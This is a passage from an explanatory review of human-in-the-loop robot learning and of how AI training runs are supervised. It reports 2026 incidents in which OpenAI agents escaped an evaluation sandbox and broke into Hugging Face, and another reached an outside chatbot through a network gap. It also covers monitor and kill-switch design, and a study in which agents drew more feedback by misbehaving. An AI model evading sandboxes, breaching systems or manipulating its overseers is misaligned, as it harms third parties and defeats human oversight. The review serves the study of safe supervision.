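| 0.7 | The lowest four | 3.3 | 4.0 | Slow |
| 0.9 | All five | 4.4 | 4.2 | Fast |

An agent that compared plain averages would choose the fast push, as in the last row. A very low threshold, however, can make an agent too cautious. If the only alternative to the fast push were staying still, which always returns 0, an agent with a threshold of 0.1 would never move, while one with a threshold of 0.5 would push. Zhang and colleagues found that both extremes slowed learning in their simulated tasks, and chose 0.5 for two tasks and 0.7 for the other two.

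The method is less cautious about harm than it seems, because the penalty for a safety violation is only a tenth of the reward for a success. For example, a risky action might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise cause a violation, while a safe one succeeds eight times in ten and otherwise runs out of time. If we ignore discounting, the worst five of ten outcomes average (−1 + 4 × 10)/5 = 7.8 for the risky action and (2 × 0 + 3 × 10)/5 = 6 for the safe one, so at a threshold of 0.5 the agent takes the risk. With a penalty of −100, the risky action would average −12 and the agent would choose the safe one.

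As with any penalty, the operator still has to prevent the first accident. The agent can also only choose from the actions its policy suggests, and these may all be dangerous.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues counted how often the robot left its workspace, moved too fast or hit itself. On a task where the robot pushes boxes to their targets, removing the cautious choice added an average of 28 violations over the whole of training and reduced the success rate by 13.4 per cent. A separate change to the formula that trains the networks reduced violations but also cut success by 30.7 per cent, because the robot became too cautious to finish the job. People chose when to intervene in these simulations, but trained policies supplied the corrections.

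On the two physical tasks, GAINS reached a success rate of over 90 per cent within 35 to 60 minutes. Zhang and colleagues calculated the success rate over the latest ten training episodes, averaged it over three training runs, and counted any episode with a human intervention as a failure.

### When people are consistent in some directions only

A correction can also be reliable in some respects but not others. Someone who guides a plug into a socket by remote control may get the height right every time but turn the robot's wrist differently on each attempt.

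SiLRI, from December 2025, learns a model of what the person would do in each state and how much their behaviour varies there. It then adjusts the agent's balance between imitating the person and pursuing reward in that state. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) object that SiLRI makes this adjustment for the whole action, although people may be consistent in one part of the movement and not in another.

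BEE, from September 2026, starts with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. This model stays fixed during training, and a small policy learns to adjust the movements it proposes. When a person overrides a movement, the software stores both the original proposal and the correction. A second network learns from these pairs to predict how the person would correct a new proposal, and how much the correction would vary in each dimension of the movement, such as each joint angle. The agent then pursues reward, subject to a limit on

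average over dimensions of ((agent's movement − predicted correction) / predicted spread)²

On the phone-charging task, the spread of people's corrections was about three times as large in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. Because the formula squares the ratio, the same deviation counts about nine times as much in the most consistent joint, so the agent stays close to the person's actions in that joint and has more freedom to find better ones in the others.

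Each real task had a budget of 90 episodes, including 20 human corrections collected in advance. The table gives success over three rounds of 20 trials. RLT also trains a small policy on top of the fixed model, but it does not estimate how consistent the corrections are.

| Task | Fixed model alone | RLT | BEE | Human control, RLT | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
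| Hang up a bag of snacks | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85.3% | 65.3% |

The charger and cloth figures cover only the final, precise part of each task. BEE did best throughout, but on the cloth task a person was still in control for almost two-thirds of the training steps. RLT reached 97 per cent success on the charger with about three times as much online data, so part of BEE's advantage is speed of learning. Training with DAgger, which simply copies the corrections, lowered success on the charger from the starting model's 90 per cent to 63 per cent.

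Zhao and colleagues also tested HIL-SERL and SiLRI on the snack task and a simulated task. Both scored 0 per cent, and the operator had to control the robot at least 90 per cent of the time. Neither method starts with a pretrained robot model, and 90 episodes are very few for learning a task that lasts up to a minute. The result is better evidence of the value of pretraining than of how well SiLRI handles unreliable corrections.

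Pretraining also takes human time. The team adapted the fixed model to each task with 200 to 900 demonstrations of 30 to 60 seconds each, or roughly 2 to 15 hours per task, which the intervention rates do not include.

### Treating an intervention as a preference

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, May 2026) trains a policy on both the action a person rejects and the one they choose, as HACO and PVP do. It stores the two actions as a pair and moves the policy towards the chosen one and away from the rejected one, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning from a success reward.

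A learned gate decides how strongly each preference counts. Where a person has intervened, the gate learns to match

σ(value of the human's action − value of the agent's current action)

where σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the human's action is worth 1 more than the agent's, the result is 0.73. If the two are equally good it is 0.5, and if the human's is worth 1 less it is 0.27. In states the robot reaches without an intervention, training pushes the gate towards 0, so the preferences don't spread to situations that nobody judged.

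The only task reward is 1 for success, so the two values should rarely differ by more than about 1. The person's choice therefore keeps some influence wherever they stepped in, even when the agent's estimates favour a different action. This could preserve a safety habit that the reward doesn't capture, but it also preserves some of the person's mistakes.

Mo and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had to press a bell, push a ball and move a bag of sand. They report strong success rates, faster learning and much less human intervention than with earlier methods. Success rates can miss differences in how the robot completes a task, such as how it approaches the bell. It should press the button from above, because a push from the side can tip the bell over. With the preferences, the policy kept to the approach that the operator had enforced, whereas without them it aimed for quick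 contact and often moved sideways close to the surface.

### Replacing the person's vigilance

In *UniIntervene* (June 2026), a learned system does most of the work of detecting when a robot is stuck and correcting it. A neural network predicts the result of the robot's current action and estimates how close the task is to completion, on a scale from 0 to 1. If progress stalls, the software searches stored episodes for a similar situation that led to a better one. A recovery policy then moves the robot towards that better state.

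The system measures stalling over the last eight steps with the formula

risk = (1 − V) × sum of 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − gain i steps ago)

where V is the current estimate of progress and i runs from 0 to 7. The software steps in when the predicted risk reaches 0. If V is 0.3 and has not changed for eight steps, the risk is about 0.7 × 5.7 × 0.005 = 0.02, so the recovery policy takes over. If V has risen by 0.01 at every step, the risk is −0.02 and the robot carries on.

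The formula does not account for danger. An arm that gains 0.01 per step still has a risk of −0.02 when its elbow is swinging towards the operator's hand. The developers rely on a person to handle unsafe situations, and that person can still take over at any time. With the system, they may not have to correct a stuck robot, but they still have to watch for accidents.

The developers tested five tasks, including inserting a memory card and folding a towel, with 20 trials each. Success averaged 88 per cent, compared with 81 for HIL-SERL, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. With only 100 trials per method, the difference in success could easily be due to chance, but the reduction in human control is more convincing. However, the progress estimates came from recordings of both successes and failures, so the system could learn to help the robot only after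 some failures had been recorded.

*One Demonstration Is Enough* (Liu et al., July 2026) presents AutoSERL, a method that aims to do without routine human corrections. It uses a single successful demonstration to guide the robot as it explores and to bring it back from failure regions that the designers define in advance.

The *UniIntervene++* experiments of October 2026 compared AutoSERL with the other methods on five tasks, with 60 trials per task. AutoSERL succeeded in 73.67 per cent of trials, and people controlled 14.29 per cent of the training steps. It did best at inserting a USB plug (88 per cent) and worst at moving a ring (53 per cent). In one attempt at the ring task, the gripper closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL steered the arm back to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, so the arm moved to the target without the ring. The original UniIntervene averaged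 83.67 per cent, the same as HIL-SERL, with people controlling 18.84 per cent of the steps.

UniIntervene++ reduced human control much further by learning when to use each of three controllers: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a program written for the task, with steps such as opening the gripper and trying again. A scheduler learns the value of each controller and receives a small penalty for using either of the last two. It also periodically runs the policy without help to check how much it has improved. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training.

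Automatic help therefore replaced human help, but the robots still needed a lot of help. On average, a person or one of the two helper controllers was in control for 56 per cent of the training steps. In tests on two tasks without the task program, the robot learned neither. A programmer has to supply this program beforehand, and the intervention rate doesn't include the programmer's time.

It also doesn't include the time spent watching the robot. On the ring task, people controlled the robot for only about 24 seconds of a 131-minute run, but someone had to be on hand for the rest. The developers say that people took over mainly early in training, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states.

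### Whether anyone counted the harm

None of these comparisons on physical robots reports a count of collisions, excessive force or broken parts during training. Luo and colleagues measured success, speed and interventions. The tests of BEE, UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ compared methods by success and human control, and they provide only those measures for SiLRI and AutoSERL. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026) reports autonomous success, human intervention and efficiency on five tasks. Mo and colleagues illustrate safer motion at the bell with example trajectories. Zhang and colleagues counted safety violations only in simulation. They did not allow violations on their real robots, so the operator had to prevent them. They don't report how often the operator stepped in to prevent a violation or whether this always worked.

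The nearest thing to evidence about damage is that, after HIL-SERL had trained on a computer's parts, the robot assembled the whole computer and it started up. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that training had not damaged the delicate components. It shows that the installed parts still worked, but not how often the robot pressed too hard or whether the team had replaced any parts along the way.

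A falling intervention rate can't fill this gap, since the robot may have become safer, the operator may have grown more tolerant, or software may now be making the corrections. In the BEE experiments, operators stepped in when the robot was about to fail in a way it couldn't recover from, such as dropping a bag of snacks.

The usual measures, test success rate and the share of training steps controlled by people, don't capture harm done during training. Suppose two robot arms each insert a plug in 95 of 100 test trials, and people controlled 2 per cent of the training steps for both. Both arms score the same, even if one never pressed harder than 10 newtons during training and the other exceeded 40 newtons in 30 attempts and loosened the socket. We therefore can't rank these methods by safety or tell whether a learned intervener prevents as many accidents as the person it replaces.

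Developers could count at least some of this harm with little extra work. The policies in HIL-SERL and OHP-RL can already take force readings as input, and the UniIntervene++ scheduler keeps force statistics for each stretch of control. Developers could publish the number of contacts above a stated force, emergency stops, and replaced parts. Near misses with people would be harder to count, because the arm's force readings don't change when it passes close to a hand without touching it.

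## How supervision works outside the laboratory

Once an agent has learned a little, its overseer waits for long periods and then has to act within a second or two. Even people who are paying attention are inconsistent in judging when to act, as Zhang and colleagues' recordings of robot failures showed.

Outside experiments, much of the evidence comes from reports on single incidents. We can use such a report to establish that a failure happens and trace how it came about. We can't use it to estimate how often the failure happens, because it leaves out the hours in which the same arrangement worked, or to determine whether another method would have prevented the harm.

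### How trainers respond to a learning agent

In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues studied the trainers instead of the usual subject, the agent. Students at the University of Texas taught an agent to play Tetris, using one key to reward its last move and another to punish it. The agent predicted how its trainer would rate each possible move and normally chose the one with the highest predicted rating.

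The researchers' main guess was that people who knew they were teaching would give much less feedback once the agent seemed to play reasonably well. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from them and 30 others that they were criticising a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often and trained equally good agents. On both measures, a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over a difference by more than four to one.

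In the second experiment, one group of students trained agents that always made what they predicted to be the best move. A second group's agents reacted to inattention by choosing worse moves whenever their trainer gave feedback less often. A third group's agents also made worse moves, but in response to the feedback of a trainer in the second group, so the students' own attention did not affect when those moves came.

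Across all 79 students, the misbehaving agents did not get significantly more feedback, and they learned to play significantly worse. Knox and colleagues then looked only at students whose agents had learned to play well. In this subset, the agents that reacted to inattention got more feedback than the well-behaved ones, but the difference was only marginally significant, and the two groups had just 10 and 16 students. Knox and colleagues conclude that an agent can draw more feedback from its trainer by behaving worse, which is a stronger claim than such a small sample supports.

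A designer could keep a robot's overseer awake by mixing simulated dangers into what the overseer sees. This would give the overseer something to do and let the designer measure how many dangers they miss. Having the robot misbehave for the same purpose would be a bad idea if its misbehaviour can injure someone.

The differences between trainers were much larger. After 720 moves, 23 of the 79 students had an agent that cleared at most one line per game, while 47 had one that cleared more than 100. Much of the robot research uses only one or two expert operators, so it can't show this spread.

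The wording of the instructions seems to matter too. In the first experiment, the students were told to press a key if the agent made a good or bad move. In the second, they were told to press it if they felt they needed to reward or punish the agent, and they gave less feedback, as the researchers had intended. An overseer told to "step in if you need to" may do less than one told to judge every action.

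People also break rules that the software depends on. Knox and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people teaching a robot about objects often took an object away before the robot had finished moving. Software that recorded the movement as complete would learn something false.

None of this measures how well people watch for danger. The sessions were short, nothing in Tetris can hurt anyone, and the students had plenty of time to respond to each move.

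### The fatal test drive in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, examined the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

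As in human-in-the-loop training, a person oversaw a machine and had to intervene when it failed. The driver sat at the controls of a car that could usually drive itself and took over when it couldn't. The car was being tested and was not learning as it drove, so the case is not evidence about how interventions change an agent's policy.

The operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes NTSB findings that she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Video from inside the car showed that she had looked away from the road for an extended period. Attention can therefore fail early in a session. The robot arms in the previous section trained for longer than 19 minutes, taking between half an hour and six hours per task.

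Uber's design relied heavily on the operator to stay attentive and step in. The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk, according to NTSB findings reported by Fortune (2019). The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking did not work while Uber's system was driving.

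The software detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, which was too late for a warning to the operator to help. At 18 metres per second (about 40 miles an hour), a car whose driver takes one second to react travels 18 metres before the brakes go on. If braking slows it by 7 metres per second every second, it travels another 23 metres before it stops. To stop in time, the driver therefore has to notice the danger about 2.3 seconds before impact. With 1.2 seconds' notice, the car brakes for about 0.2 seconds and hits the pedestrian at nearly full speed. A driver who was watching the road and saw the pedestrian as early as the sensors did would have had more than twice the time needed.

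This is a problem for methods such as ThriftyDAgger and AGSA, in which software decides when to call the person. In Tempe, the software that would have had to call for help had itself failed to interpret the scene. A separate monitor might have done better, but only if it detected what the driving system missed.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is evidence that Uber fixed this fault, but much weaker evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual situation, because Uber's engineers knew about this one when they revised the software.

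### Training runs at AI developers in 2026

AI developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which write text and computer code, to carry out long tasks with software tools. People can't watch every action. If 1,000 agents train at once and each acts every five seconds, they take 200 actions per second. At 0.8 seconds per action, the time per observation used in the formula for human labor in Pong, judging them all would take 160 people working without a break. Reading a program takes far longer than checking a Pong screen, so supervising agents that write code would take even more people.

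Developers therefore restrict what the agents can reach and use other models to monitor them. In the system OpenAI has described, review comes after the action, so its training runs do not test humans blocking actions before they happen.

Two incidents in 2026 exposed weaknesses in this arrangement. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents rather than training them, and its monitors for misbehaviour were not active in those evaluations, according to Diario TI's report on OpenAI's monitoring.

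OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

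The second incident came a month later, on 20 September, during training. An agent had to find obscure information without internet access. It found a gap in its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. After a simple test question, it sent 18 requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

This time the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI admitting to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after the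 alert. If the 30-minute rule from August applied to this alert, they exceeded the limit by about two hours.

The operator in Tempe failed to notice the danger. In the September run, somebody was looking at the alert within minutes, and the delay came from deciding what to do about it. A faster or more accurate monitor would not have solved that problem.

Such a delay matters more when harm develops quickly. In July, more than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape and the break-in at Hugging Face, so if an alert had come promptly, stopping the agents two and a half hours later would still have been in time to prevent it. But an agent that acts every five seconds takes 1,800 actions in two and a half hours, and a single action may be enough to delete a database.

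OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's report on OpenAI's Control Room. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training than afterwards, because it is less certain how a model in training will behave. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment, to find gaps before an agent in training does. Cutting off the internet may reduce decision quality, since an agent that never practises on live websites may be worse at using them later.

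Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. The company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. We therefore can't count the delay as a response to a failure of supervision.

### How closely anyone reviews the agents' actions

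OpenAI published a fuller account of its monitoring on 29 October. In its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, a reviewing model checks the agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

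If the reviewer flags something, a second model investigates. It can read the agent's whole history and run code to test the evidence. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the agent's transcript with network records and decides whether to alert a person. Human responders therefore see only what several layers of software have passed on.

The learned blockers in the Atari experiments scored each action before it reached the game. OpenAI's reviewer reads stretches of work that the agent has already finished, so it can stop harmful behaviour only after the first harmful action. Preventing that first action depends on the isolation of the training environment, which had a gap in September.

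For much of its other work, OpenAI first uses small classifiers, which take less compute to run than the reviewing model, to look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. The reviewing model then checks the cases they flag, plus a random 5 per cent of the activity they passed, so that OpenAI can estimate how many problems they miss. If the reviewing model found 10 real problems in that sample, OpenAI would estimate that the classifiers had missed about 200 in total. The estimate leaves out any problem that the reviewing model fails to recognise.

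All this replaces human labour with computing. In August, OpenAI said this monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the models it monitors, though the figure varied widely between types of work.

OpenAI has also tried involving the user more directly. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways when OpenAI staff began to use it. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because a step that looks harmless by itself may be part of an attempt to get around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it. This resembles the agent-gated methods, but OpenAI introduced it for employees using the model, where someone is already working with each agent.

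OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the records of the July incident. The new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Staff would have had more than 30 hours to act before the break-in, though an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Nobody has published an independent check of OpenAI's reconstruction, and like Uber's claim about its revised software, it concerns a failure that the engineers already knew about.

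OpenAI tracks the monitors' flags throughout training and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. In *How we measure alignment*, it acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that safeguards which block actions make it harder to learn how a model would act without them. Developers could recover some of this information by recording the actions that agents propose, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong.

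### Making sure a run stops

On 9 November, OpenAI presented a system called Control Room for stopping research jobs. Every job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before it produces any output for that job. Once a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that the method doesn't depend on the experiment's own code, which individual researchers write and change often. For the most advanced models, if Control Room breaks down, every request fails until it is working again.

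The model's output stops within 35 seconds of the order. In the example of 1,000 agents that each act every five seconds, they would take up to 7,000 more actions in that time, compared with 1.8 million in two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, and in September the long delay was in deciding to give it. A monitor that orders the stop by itself removes that delay, but false alarms could end useful runs.

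OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether the system stops too many jobs or too few.

### Safety cases

OpenAI also wants to settle more of these questions before a run begins. On 29 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

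According to OpenAI, the September run relied on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first was false. The second held, but the response broke down after the alert, a stage that neither assumption covered.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should now review each safety case, and each of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of a run should also be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. Otherwise, a manager who stops a run is blamed for the delay, but nobody in particular is held responsible for letting it continue.

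The guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That would protect against an overseer who is asleep or distracted, as in Tempe. It might not have helped in September, when a person had started working on the alert within three minutes. If opening an alert counts as acknowledging it, a run can continue for as long as the staff remain undecided. OpenAI's August rule is stricter on this point because it requires a pause unless the team can show that the alarm is false.

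Other recommendations are meant to reduce the number of harmful actions that agents propose. Developers should fix flaws in training tasks that agents could exploit for rewards, and penalise attempts to exploit them, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. But the software that assigns rewards should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, the agent could get higher rewards by writing reasoning that looks innocent, and the monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Langlois and Everitt describe this incentive for an agent to change what it shows the overseer instead of what it is trying to do.

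Developers should also keep the agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. This would help investigators work out what an agent did, but only after the event.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Evidence about one model may not apply to the next, whereas an engineer who tests a valve until it fails can expect the next valve of the same design to behave similarly.

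On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed shared limits on how capable the industry's models may become. The first limit would require developers to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour before they build a more powerful one (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. It also cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause, since a developer that stops to repair its safeguards can't know whether its rivals would do the same. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
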